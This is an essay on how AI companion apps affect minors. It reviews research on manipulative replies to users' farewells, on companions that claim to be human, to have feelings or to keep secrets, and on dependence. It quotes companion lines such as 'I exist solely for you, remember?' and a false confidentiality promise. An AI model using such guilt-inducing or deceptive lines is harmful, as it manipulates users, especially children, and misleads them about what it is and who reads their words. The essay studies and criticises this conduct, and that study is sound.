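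Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's account as centred on the influencer. That focus is more useful for assigning blame than for protecting children, because a child loses the same sleep whatever anyone at the company intended.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out versions of a platform and keeps whichever raises engagement. One could say that manipulation needs no intention, that such an algorithm can't manipulate, or that it manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as influence exerted without concern for whether it shows people real reasons to do what the influencer wants. Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate simply by aiming to get another person to do what they want while being reckless about how.

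Baron's description fits a company that trains a companion to prolong conversations, leaves the method to the software and never checks it. If its staff read transcripts full of messages like the one about the box and change nothing, they can hardly call the effect unintended. A small toy maker that licenses another company's model and knows little about its training is less culpable, though it could still have tested how the toy responds to "goodnight".

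It therefore helps to ask separately whether a message manipulates a child and whether a company is to blame. The first depends on how the message affects the child, and the second on what the company intended, knew and could have checked. On this approach, a system with no intentions of its own can still produce manipulative messages.

### What companions reply to "goodbye"

The best evidence of such messages comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues. They studied farewells because a user who says goodbye has made clear that she wants to leave.

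They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three sets of conversations for sixty common expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellbeing companion, and in 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Users were more likely to say goodbye the longer they had talked, and did so in over half of the longest conversations.

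The researchers then audited six popular apps, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to play the users, although the paper's abstract calls the 1,200 farewells "real". GPT-4o exchanged four rounds of messages with a companion, then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two people independently judged whether each reply was manipulative.

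| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's average of 37.4% covers the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The 37.4% figure replaces the 43% in the paper's first version.

The manipulative replies fell into six types. The most common type, about a third of them, suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion, pressed the user to answer a question, or hinted at something she would miss. Some described physically holding her back, and a few ignored the goodbye.

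These replies came after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship. The audit doesn't show why they occurred. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character may refuse to let someone leave because its creator described it as, say, a jealous vampire. The cause could also be training or the company's instructions. Chai, which has published a lot about lengthening conversations, had the lowest rate of the five, so a company's general interest in engagement doesn't predict how its companions handle farewells.

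Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave without pressing them to stay. It is a public benefit corporation (a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose) and sold no premium extras at the time of the audit. But it differs from the other apps in so many ways that we can't tell which difference mattered. The audit was also done before late May 2025, when the researchers began testing the messages on people, and the apps may have changed since.

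### Whether the messages work on adults

In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for fifteen minutes to a chatbot called Jessie. The software then told them to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
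|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 |

The paper's headline claim is that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14×". This figure refers to messages sent after the "one more thing" reply, which plays on the fear of missing out. On average, people who got that reply sent nearly 16 times as many messages as those who got a neutral goodbye. That is an increase of more than 14 times the neutral figure, so the two numbers probably describe the same result.

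Both figures are large because the comparison group sent almost no messages. The other four replies produced four to seven times as many messages as the neutral goodbye, or about one extra message and 26 to 47 extra seconds. By the paper's figures, the five apps in the audit used the reply with the largest effect, a hint at something the user would miss, in only about 6% of farewells.

Some of the extra messages came from people who were still trying to leave, rather than from renewed interest. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving.

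### Curiosity, anger and politeness

Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and keen to continue they had felt when Jessie replied. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which tests whether a message changed a feeling and whether that feeling was associated with staying longer.

Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" reply on how long people stayed and how many messages and words they wrote. The reply hints at something people don't know, and the easiest way to find out is to ask. In the sampled conversations that followed this reply, everyone showed curiosity, often by writing something like "Sure what is it?" Anger was linked to more messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not to more time. People sent a complaint or a correction and then left. One wrote "you're going to stop existing lol" to a companion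 that had claimed to exist only for them.

Neither guilt nor the expectation of enjoying more conversation explained any of the effects. This finding comes from a mediation analysis, which is weaker evidence than the experiment itself because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings. A second experiment, with 1,160 adults, strengthens the result on enjoyment. Compared with a neutral goodbye, the "one more thing" reply raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but did not change expected enjoyment. This is evidence against the defence that people stay because they are having a good time, at least in the minutes after a goodbye.

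Politeness also played a part. Over 40% of the people who kept writing did so courteously, rising to more than half among those who had just been told "I exist solely for you". Some reassured the chatbot, and one person offered to talk again after eight that evening, even though the chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm. Such people may feel no guilt but still find it rude to leave while someone is talking to them.

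In the last experiment, 1,137 adults read one farewell exchange and judged the fictional company behind it. The needy and coercive replies made people much more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. The "one more thing" reply had neither effect. De Freitas told Karpas (2026) in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* that people are "not very good at detecting" this tactic. His results are less clear-cut, since participants did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though they didn't hold it against the company.

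This gives companies an awkward incentive. A company that acts on complaints would remove the reply in which the companion says it exists solely for its user, but keep the one in which it says it has something left to say, which kept people talking longest of the replies tested.

### Whether the results extend to minors

No minors took part in these experiments. The participants' average age was between 42 and 46, and De Freitas and colleagues leave adolescents to future research. Applying the findings to minors depends on several further claims, some better supported than others.

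1. *Minors receive such messages.* Many have used apps like those in the audit, but an app may treat an account registered to a 14-year-old differently, and Character.AI has since closed open-ended chat to minors. Researchers could repeat the audit with accounts registered at different ages, and include the general chatbots that far more minors use.

2. *Minors say goodbye.* The three sets of conversations were not broken down by age. A child whose parents have taught her to say goodnight to everyone may well say it to a companion, but another may drop the tablet in the middle of a sentence.

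3. *The messages hold minors at least as well as adults.* This is plausible for curiosity. In the second experiment "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't need a close relationship or much shared history. It is less clear for politeness, because a nine-year-old may have fewer qualms than a 45-year-old about being rude to a machine.

4. *Minors are worse at defending themselves.* A later summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, from April 2026, adds that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to stay out of curiosity. Young children who don't know that a company gains from their attention have less reason to suspect anything. Teenagers might be quicker to suspect it than adults who have never used a companion.

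5. *Staying costs them something.* The adults were taking part in a paid study and typically stayed about a minute longer than they had to. A child in bed at eleven has more to lose, but nobody had capped her conversation at ten more minutes, and the experiments can't show how long she would stay.

The case for applying the adult results to children is strongest for teenagers and appeals to curiosity. It would be surprising if a trick that works on adults within five minutes had no effect on a 15-year-old, although the size of the effect could differ a lot. For younger children and appeals to guilt, the adult results are a poor guide to whether the effect would be stronger or weaker.

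### The urge to look after a companion

De Freitas has since proposed a reason why needy messages might matter more in a long relationship. In a working paper from May 2026, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, he applies attachment theory, the psychology of how people bond with those who care for them. Attached people stay close to the other person, feel distressed when separated, turn to that person for comfort, and gain confidence to explore from the relationship. De Freitas argues that users of companions show all four signs. Some Replika users, for instance, make the companion part of their lunch break or bedtime routine.

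The more unusual part of his proposal, as the Harvard Business School AI Institute reports it, is that companions seem to need care as well as offer it. People readily respond to signs of need, and a companion that talks as if it had feelings shows them constantly. A user can come to feel responsible for the companion, so that leaving it seems like neglect. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) raises a similar concern about companions that express high attachment anxiety, roughly a constant fear of abandonment, but its account of how this might harm people is openly speculative.

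The farewell experiments give the idea little direct support so far. "I exist solely for you" was the least effective of the five replies, and guilt explained none of its effect. But De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that guilt would appear in a single short conversation, because it usually arises between people who are already close. A fairer test would give adults a companion for two months and then randomly assign some of them a needy farewell. If the idea is right, that farewell should keep people talking much longer than it would have on the first day.

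Older toys also produced this urge. The Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy from 1996, had a small on-screen creature that died if its owner didn't look after it. Karpas recounts that children and adults knew it wasn't alive but became attached to it anyway. The sociologist Sherry Turkle concluded that such toys push "our evolutionary buttons". A Tamagotchi made the same few demands of every owner, but an AI companion can call a child by name and remind her that she promised to come back.

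Looking after a pretend creature can also be good play, as it is for the child who helps the fox find his sister. His sadness gives her something to do in the story, and he is no worse off if she stops for the night. The lonely companion, however, starts to need her when she says goodnight, and she can help only by staying.

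## Relational deception: what a child is led to believe

*Relational deception* means causing someone to hold false beliefs about what a companion is, feels, needs or is loyal to. For example, a child who stays up because her companion says it will be lonely may believe that it will be. Relational deception often occurs with manipulation, but either can happen alone. A teenager can give in to a guilt trip without believing it. A ten-year-old might tell a talking bear about her parents' quarrels because she wrongly believes it keeps secrets, even if the bear never gets her to play longer than she wants.

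### What companions claim

A child can hold any one of these four beliefs about an AI companion without holding the others: that it is human; that it feels love, loneliness or need; that it is loyal and keeps secrets; and that the bond is mutual and will last.

Some companions say they are human. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, describes asking several of them in early November 2026 whether they were. A character on the Nastia app replied that it was "fully flesh and blood". Characters on Character.AI, Nomi and Kindroid also said they were human, although the one on Kindroid added "mostly". Pi, another chatbot, said it was an AI. These few exchanges with an adult show that such answers occur, but not how often, or whether an account registered to a minor would get them. Two of the characters were time travellers and one was Oscar Wilde, so their answers might pass as part of a story. But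 a child who has started to wonder whether a companion is human would ask in the same words and could get the same answer.

A child would struggle to tell from the conversation alone whether she is talking to a person or an AI. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which judges mistook GPT-4.5, playing a persona, for the human in 73% of conversations.

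Characters in the same November tests also claimed to have feelings. The Oscar Wilde character said "I feel pain, I feel joy", and the one on Nomi claimed to have emotions "just like everyone else". Claims to need the user tend to appear when she tries to leave, as in the farewells that play on guilt.

When two American consumer groups tested a Character.AI character that posed as a therapist, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." Yet according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, the company states in its documentation that it trains its models on users' interactions, and it has since put users' conversations up for sale.

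Toys encouraged children to believe in a mutual bond long before language models did. The Furby, a furry robot from the late 1990s, first spoke an invented language and gradually switched to English. Turkle (2007), in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, describes a study of 30 primary-school children who took Furbies home. Most became convinced they had taught theirs to speak English. Katherine, aged five, was confident hers loved her back. When the toys began to break, most children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby cured.

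Companions can now express the bond in words. In De Freitas's audit of popular apps, one companion replied to a farewell with "I exist solely for you, remember?", although the same software can say this to every other user. The company also decides how long the bond lasts, as minors on Character.AI found when the company closed open-ended chat to them.

These examples don't yet show that companies wrong children. That conclusion needs an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

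1. The companion's design invites a false belief.
2. The child forms that belief.
3. The company gains from it.
4. The child has an interest in knowing the truth.

### Does the design invite a false belief?

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that deception doesn't require intention. On this view, a chatbot can deceive people into thinking it loves them even if the company never meant it to. Sharkey and Sharkey focus on the one who ends up with the false belief rather than on whoever caused it. Birds leave the viceroy butterfly alone because its markings resemble those of the inedible monarch, though the viceroy doesn't intend to mislead them. Some people with dementia take a therapy doll for a real baby and give up their bed to it, though the doll's makers never intended this. Sharkey and Sharkey argue that a robot likewise deceives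 people if its appearance and behaviour create the illusion that it feels or cares. As with manipulation, intention matters mainly for assigning blame.

An AI companion's claims to have feelings raise a harder problem, because they deceive a child only if she comes to believe something false. Sharkey and Sharkey hold that robots are not capable of feelings and won't be in the foreseeable future. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, are more cautious. They distinguish a system's performance from the capacities behind it, and they do not assume that it is always a mistake to attribute mental states to AI.

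Even if it is an open question whether the model feels anything, a companion's "I'm lonely" can still mislead, because the child takes it as evidence of loneliness. A friend who says she is lonely usually says so because she is, but when Mira, the invented pilot, says it, the words come from her description or from the model's training. If the company changed "gets lonely easily" to "likes her own company" in that description, the same model would write that Mira was glad of some peace. Her words are therefore no guide to what the model feels, if anything, and the child is wrong at least in believing that Mira has told her how she feels.

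In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher defends a view under which many companions would not count as deceptive. Nobody can look directly into another person's mind, so people have to judge from a partner's behaviour whether that partner loves them. Danaher argues that people should judge robots in the same way. If a robot consistently behaves as though it cares, that is the best evidence anyone could have that it does. He calls this *ethical behaviourism*, and it is a claim about evidence, not about what feelings are. He disagrees with Turkle, who insists that a relationship depends on what the robot feels as well as on what the person feels.

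Danaher distinguishes two things that critics tend to conflate. In *superficial state deception*, a robot signals a capacity or feeling it lacks, which he thinks usually isn't deception at all. In *hidden state deception*, a robot conceals a capacity it has, for example by looking away while a hidden camera keeps filming. He considers this much more serious.

Danaher's standard is demanding because the behaviour has to be complete and consistent. A robot that shows affection but at other times acts against its user's interests may be, in his words, a "conniving companion". Mira's displays of loneliness fail this test if they regularly keep a tired child awake. A chatbot also provides less behaviour to judge than the robots Danaher has in mind, and a company can reverse that behaviour by editing a sentence.

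Children also treat dolls and imaginary friends as if they had feelings, and few people would accuse a doll's maker of deceiving them. Turkle argues that a doll is different from a robot because it is passive. A child supplies the doll's wishes and can decide that it is happy or asleep, whereas a robot that calls out "Hug me!" makes a demand she didn't invent. She has even more control over an imaginary friend, since she can hardly be wrong about someone she made up. But she can't decide that an AI companion has stopped being lonely. A passive toy can still give rise to a false belief, as the therapy dolls show, but with a companion the child is believing what the product itself told her.

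In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) doubt that anyone can draw a firm line between design that builds trust and design that deceives. Their reasons are that people naturally see human qualities in things, chatbots sound human because they learned from human language, and a companion with no human qualities wouldn't be much of a companion. Their doubt seems right about tone and humour, but it is less convincing about a sentence like "I'm human", which Pi avoided while staying friendly. Pi did go on to say that it was "fully present", so a company that corrects one belief may still encourage another.

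### What children of different ages believe

Whether a child believes what a companion says about its own mind may depend on which mental capacities it claims to have. Psychologists distinguish *agency*, which includes planning and deciding, from *experience*, the capacity to feel things such as pain or joy. In *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, children credited an AI called SmartBot with about as much agency as a human, Ms Shelby, but with significantly less capacity for experience. An earlier study found the same pattern when children aged four to eight compared a smart speaker with a person.

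Younger children may still attribute a good deal of feeling to a chatbot. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) had 23 American children aged five and six make up stories with Fluffo, a chatbot that used GPT-4 and appeared as a red panda with an expressive animated face. The children also made up stories with a parent, and then with both together. Afterwards the researchers asked them yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and the parent could do, five on each kind of ability. The scores below are the average number of yeses.

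| Ability | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing, hearing and other perception | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Emotions such as happiness and sadness | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Imagination, such as pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Knowing, understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |

The children didn't think Fluffo was just like a parent, but on average they credited him with most of the emotions on the list. At least one child said no to all five questions about Fluffo's emotions, and others said yes to all five. The sample was small and entirely white, most of the parents had degrees, and only two of the children had used an AI chatbot before.

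What children are told about a machine also affects how they judge it. In *The Minds That Matter*, children rated robots described as having a mind, a heart or a body as smarter than a control robot. The robot with a mind scored 2.28 on average, the one with a heart 1.51 and the control 0.79. Children rated the robot with a mind as smarter than the control from the age of six, but as smarter than the one with a heart only from the age of seven. A young child who is told that a toy has feelings may therefore conclude that it is clever too, and perhaps that its advice is good.

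The broadest evidence on older children comes from *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026), a review of 35 studies. The review groups its findings by the psychologist Jean Piaget's developmental stages, which run roughly from two to six, six to twelve, and twelve upwards. Children in all three groups made friends with chatbots. Only children in the two older groups confided in chatbots or recognised disclaimers such as "As an AI language model...", and only teenagers treated a chatbot as a romantic partner.

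Some of these differences rest on very little evidence. The finding about disclaimers comes from two studies and the one about romance from a single study, so younger children may be missing because few researchers asked them. Earlier research on physical devices found that belief in machine minds tends to decline with age, but age made no difference to how children saw SmartBot. The SmartBot researchers suggest that a chatbot without a body may blur the line between machine and person for longer.

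### Pretending and believing

Fluffo's scores are hard to interpret because the children may have been playing. The researchers had introduced him as a character who lived in the nearby mountains. A child who says Fluffo can be happy may mean that he can be happy in the way a bear in a picture book can.

Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares the illusions that technology creates with magic and performance. In Sharkey and Sharkey's account of his view, the designer and the user put on the show together, and the user may know that it is a trick. Sharkey and Sharkey accept this for people with a reasonable knowledge of robotics, but think it less likely for the very young.

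Jayathilake and Ma, however, interpret much of what children do with chatbots as a willing suspension of disbelief rather than confusion about what is real. In eight of the studies they reviewed, children seemed to hold two views at once, which the reviewers call "dual consciousness". For example, a child might explain that a chatbot was "programmed by humans" and then ask it whether it was happy.

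That may be right for many children, but a child can believe both that a chatbot was programmed and that it is happy. Some children in the review thought that a chatbot was made by people and could also think for itself, which is a belief about how machines work rather than pretend play.

A teenager who says she knows her companion is only software may still think that it prefers her to its other users, or that nobody else can read what she types. Asking teenagers whether they know they are talking to an AI therefore reveals little about whether a companion has deceived them in other ways.

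Belief is easier to tell from play when acting on the belief would make a child miss something she wants. A girl who is playing that a fox is sad will leave him in the forest when her friends ring the doorbell. If she keeps them waiting because she's afraid of hurting him, she probably isn't just playing. This isn't conclusive, since some adults in the farewell experiments were polite to a chatbot without feeling guilty about leaving it. Jayathilake and Ma call for research that follows children over time, which could also show whether a game sometimes turns into a belief.

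### When a chatbot says it cares

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested how young adolescents respond when a chatbot talks like a friend. In the study, 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and a parent of each read the same two conversations in random order. In both, a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encourages the student to talk to the group. The researchers generated the conversations with GPT-4.5 and matched them for length.

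The *relational* chatbot used the first person, praised the student and promised support. At one point it said: "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The *transparent* chatbot was supportive but more impersonal. It described what many students feel and pointed out that AI doesn't experience feelings. The adolescents rated each chatbot on five-point scales:

| Rating | Relational | Transparent |
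|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeability | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Of the adolescents, 66.8% said they would rather use the relational chatbot, 13.8% chose the transparent one, and 19.4% liked both equally. These percentages exclude 31 adolescents who wanted neither or weren't sure; including them lowers the relational chatbot's share to about 60%. When choosing for their child, parents were twice as likely as the adolescents to pick the transparent chatbot, but more than half still preferred the relational one.

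The adolescents rated the transparent chatbot 0.41 points lower for helpfulness than the other chatbot. The researchers conclude that the adolescents found both similarly helpful, because this difference was not statistically significant. But it was larger than the difference in trust, which the researchers did count as real. A company that switched to the transparent style might well find that young users thought it less useful.

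The adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot were, on average, having a harder time than those who preferred the transparent one. Their parents rated their family relationships about five points lower, on a scale where ten points is one standard deviation. They reported about four points more stress and about six points more anxiety. Their friendships were worse than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. There was no clear difference in depression.

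Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent chatbot, so these comparisons depend on a small group. They also don't show whether unhappy adolescents seek out warmth or whether something else explains both the unhappiness and the preference. All participants read a chatbot's conversation with an imaginary student rather than having their own.

The study's main weakness on the question of deception is that the two chatbots differed in several ways. The relational one was warmer and also claimed to care, so its extra appeal might come entirely from the warmth. A third chatbot could have been warm without making any claim about its own feelings, with replies such as "That sounds horrible. What would you like to tell them?" If adolescents had liked it just as much, companies would have little excuse for making chatbots that claim to care.

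### What the company gains

The adolescents' stated preference for the relational style gives companies a commercial reason to use it, although no one measured whether they would have come back. Danaher suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. He draws a comparison with the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano has written for him. Mira's affection likewise comes from someone else, the company that wrote her description and may have trained the model on what brings users back.

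How much a company gains from a user's false belief depends on its business model. An app that trains its models on conversations gains when users think it keeps secrets, because they tell it more. A subscription app gains if a teenager thinks that cancelling would hurt someone. A toy maker that has already been paid and charges no monthly fee gains much less. Some false claims may earn the company nothing. For example, a historical character's claim to be human might come from the user who created the character.

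Philosophers disagree about whether it matters that the deceiver gains. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, as Sharkey and Sharkey describe their position, think that deception in robotics is wrong only when the deceiver wants to manipulate someone for their own benefit. Sharkey and Sharkey instead judge deception by its likely effects on people and society. Their view accounts better for cases such as a hospital that lends a child a talking bear, makes no money from it and leaves her thinking that the bear will miss her when she goes home, because she could be just as upset as if a company had profited. The premise about gain is therefore needed to show that a company exploits a child, but not to show that its product deceives or harms her. A company that gains from a child's false belief also has a reason not to correct it.

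### Why the truth matters to a child

Robert Sparrow, another philosopher whom Sharkey and Sharkey discuss, thinks an imaginary relationship with a robot is wrong in itself because it violates a duty to see the world as it is. That seems too strict for children. A five-year-old who thinks Fluffo likes blueberries is no worse off for it, and Sharkey and Sharkey allow that some deceptions are harmless fun.

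A more useful test is what the child would do differently if she knew the truth. If she knew that the company could use her conversations, for example, she might not describe her parents' quarrels. Sharkey and Sharkey make this point about internet-connected toys such as Hello Barbie. A child who thinks the toy is her friend may confide in it without knowing that someone could share her secrets or use them to influence what she buys, which can't happen with an ordinary teddy bear.

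A child who thinks her companion is human might tell it that she is in danger and wait for it to fetch help. One who thinks it is lonely might stay up to keep it company. Believing that the bond will last is less clearly harmful, since people also value friendships that last only a summer. The belief matters more if she has stopped making other friends because she expects the companion always to be there.

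However, a false belief can be comforting. Sharkey and Sharkey cite evidence that robot pets such as Paro, a furry seal, improve the health and wellbeing of vulnerable users. But people can enjoy stroking a robot seal without thinking that it loves them, so the comfort may not depend on the deception. Where it does, the comfort has to be weighed against the risks. Sharkey and Sharkey worry that children will come to prefer a companion that always agrees with them, but admit that such long-term harms are speculative.

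Danaher's idea of betrayal explains why promises of loyalty are especially serious. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as buying something in a shop, and thick ones, such as friendship, which bring duties of loyalty. Danaher argues that a company that markets a robot as a friend can't escape those duties by pointing out that the friend is only a robot.

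The therapist character's promise is a clear case of hidden state deception, because it invited the trust people place in a close confidant while the company reserved the right to train on what they said. Even someone who accepts Danaher's generous view of robot affection can object to it, and the objection doesn't depend on whether machines can feel. The same is true of a chatbot that says it is human when sincerely asked. Claims to have feelings are the hardest to condemn outright, and the case against them is strongest when a child gives something up because of them.

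### What telling a child changes

Some laws require that children be told a companion is an AI, but an early study suggests that even a detailed explanation may not change how children behave. In 2001, Turkle and colleagues introduced 30 children aged 5 to 13 to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. One of Cog's arms was broken, and the children wanted to sing and dance to cheer it up. Cog's main developer then spent half an hour showing them how it worked, ending with a long list of its instructions scrolling up a screen. Within minutes, the children were competing for Cog's attention again.

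Turkle compares this to looking at a scan of someone's brain, which doesn't stop anyone from treating them as a person. The comparison also suggests why the demonstration changed so little. A brain scan gives no reason to think that someone doesn't care, and a seven-year-old may not have seen a list of instructions as a reason to think Cog didn't care either. The developer explained how Cog followed movement and imitated people, without explaining that it didn't care about them.

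More pointed disclosures do seem to have an effect. In research by Caroline van Straten and others, cited in Kim and colleagues' study of chatbot styles, children attributed fewer human qualities to a robot that acknowledged its lack of human psychological capacities. They also trusted it less and felt less close to it. The results for adolescents are consistent with this, although tone may explain part of the difference. The speaker was labelled "AI" in both conversations, so the adolescents knew what it was, but they still rated the relational chatbot 3.62 out of 5 for emotional closeness.

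A child can stay attached to a companion despite knowing that it is an AI, partly because an AI label corrects only the belief that the companion is human. The child still can't tell from the label whether the companion is lonely or who can read the conversation. The character may also contradict the label, as when a chatbot on an AI app says that it is flesh and blood.

A child may sense a mind in a chatbot without believing it has one. Freire and colleagues call the sense of a mind behind fluent text "linguistic pareidolia" and compare it to seeing a face in a cloud, which people still see even though they know it is a cloud. Li and colleagues likewise suggest that people may attribute a mind to a chatbot without noticing, even when they know it is artificial. Both papers review research that is mostly about adults, and they offer this as a plausible explanation rather than a measured effect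 in children.

Some of what a child values in her companion may also be real. It does answer at midnight, and it can bring up the maths test she mentioned on Thursday. She can be attached to it for those reasons without believing anything false, so lasting attachment doesn't prove that a disclosure has failed. A better check would be to ask her, a week after the disclosure, who can see her messages and whether the companion minds when she leaves.

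A disclosure could help the child answer by telling her that Mira is a computer program, that Mira's claim to be lonely doesn't show that Mira is lonely, and that the company keeps what she types. It wouldn't have to insist that machines can't feel, as the transparent chatbot did.

The youngest children may need an adult to explain even that. The Fluffo study provides weak evidence that a parent's presence helps. When alone with Fluffo, the children who most believed that he could see and hear showed more activity in a brain region involved in thinking about other minds. They showed less when a parent was there too. The parent may have made Fluffo easier to understand, but the joint session always came last, so the children may just have got used to him. The analysis also covered at most 18 children.

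Disclosure can also have a downside. If it makes companions feel less close, adolescents with strained families and high anxiety may lose the most, because they were the most drawn to a chatbot that said it cared.

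## Autonomy and dependence: being able to stop, and learning to choose

A teenager who knows what her companion is may still find it hard to stop using it. This difficulty concerns her *autonomy*, which means governing one's own conduct by reasons one accepts. Minors can lose autonomy in two ways. In a *present loss*, a teenager wants to stop and doesn't, like a 15-year-old who decided to sleep at eleven and is still typing at one. In a *developmental loss*, a child's ability to form and act on her own aims weakens while it is still developing. A 12-year-old who takes every quarrel to a companion might never learn to settle one herself, even if she has no wish to stop.

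### Acting against one's own decision

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people, unlike other animals, have desires about their own desires. His best-known example is a drug addict who craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. When the addict gives in, he does what he wants in one sense, but he isn't governing himself.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* applies a similar distinction to design. A smoker may crave a cigarette but also want to quit. Someone who gives the smoker a cigarette serves the craving (a *first-order* preference) and ignores the wish to quit (a *second-order* one). A companion does the same if it offers another chapter to a teenager who asked it that afternoon to help her stop at ten o'clock.

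Frankfurt's account hardly applies to very young children, who may have no view about which of their desires they should act on. A seven-year-old who chats to a toy until a parent takes it away isn't breaking a resolution, and any loss of autonomy will show later.

### Keeping a future open

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the standard account of such losses in his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future". He argued that some rights belong to the adult a child will become, and that other people hold them in trust until then. A six-year-old can't choose a career, but adults can violate her right to choose one by closing off the choice before she is old enough to make it. One of his main cases concerned Amish parents who wanted to take their children out of school at about 14.

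A companion doesn't forbid a child anything, so it can threaten her future only by affecting what she becomes able to do. The philosopher Claudia Mills objected to Feinberg that every upbringing closes off some futures. For example, a child who practises the violin every day is less likely to become a gymnast. Her objection is weaker against the narrower claim that children need certain general abilities whatever life they choose, such as keeping to a decision or disagreeing with a friend without losing the friendship.

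Some teenagers believe AI has weakened abilities like these. For *The adaptive ecological trap*, Gong and Li (2026) interviewed 38 Chinese secondary-school students who often used generative AI, for schoolwork as well as company. One girl said she was losing the patience to read a moderately demanding book and kept wondering whether AI could summarise it. A boy said AI soothed him quickly, whereas a sarcastic remark from a good friend could depress him for days. Gong and Li propose a cycle in which a teenager turns to AI because of an unmet need, loses practice in meeting that need without AI, and so relies on it more.

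The interviews can't establish that cycle. Teachers nominated students who already showed signs of dependence, and the researchers kept those who answered yes to at least four of six questions, one of which asked whether they had lied about how much they used AI. Nobody had measured the students' patience or social skills before they started using AI. A friend's sarcasm can also hurt 15-year-olds who have never used a chatbot.

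### Heavy use, attachment and dependence

*Dependence* is use that a person finds hard to reduce even though it conflicts with their own goals or daily functioning. Neither long hours nor strong affection is enough to establish it, as four hypothetical teenagers illustrate.

Ana spends four hours every Saturday writing a space adventure with a character, and stops when her cousin arrives. Ben chats with his favourite character for forty minutes a night, but he has tried and failed three times to stop at ten, and he keeps missing the school bus. Ben depends on his companion, even though his sessions are much shorter than Ana's.

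Attachment to an AI and dependence on it can occur separately. Carla is so fond of her companion that she cried when an update changed its manner, but she isn't dependent on it, since she happily goes to camp for a week without it. Dev feels nothing for ChatGPT, but he is dependent on it, because he can't start an essay without it even though he wants to write his own.

*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (Lakhan, 2026) proposes a framework that assesses three things separately: how strong the attachment is, how flexibly the person can pause or adjust their use when another goal matters, and whether they have lasting distress or trouble in daily life. Under this framework, Ana and Carla would cause no concern, but Ben would if his pattern lasted. Dev falls outside it because he relies on what the AI can do, and any equally capable chatbot would serve him just as well.

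The framework has not been validated. Lakhan proposed it for research, not as a diagnosis, in a single-author editorial with no new data and no thresholds. Lakhan also warns against circular testing. If researchers define the condition partly by lost sleep, they can't then present lost sleep as something the condition predicts.

A small study of adults supports the idea that the amount of use matters less than its purpose. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked 114 adults about their motives for using AI and, a year later, gave them a ten-item scale of problematic use. People with stronger motives of any kind, including purely practical ones, tended to score higher. Using AI to manage feelings and work through difficulties accounted for much more of the link between motives and scores than how often people used AI did. If the same is true of teenagers,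 a company that looks only for long sessions could miss users like Ben.

### What surveys of minors measure

Researchers have no standard measure of dependence on chatbots. The review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* counts at least seven instruments, each supported by only a few studies.

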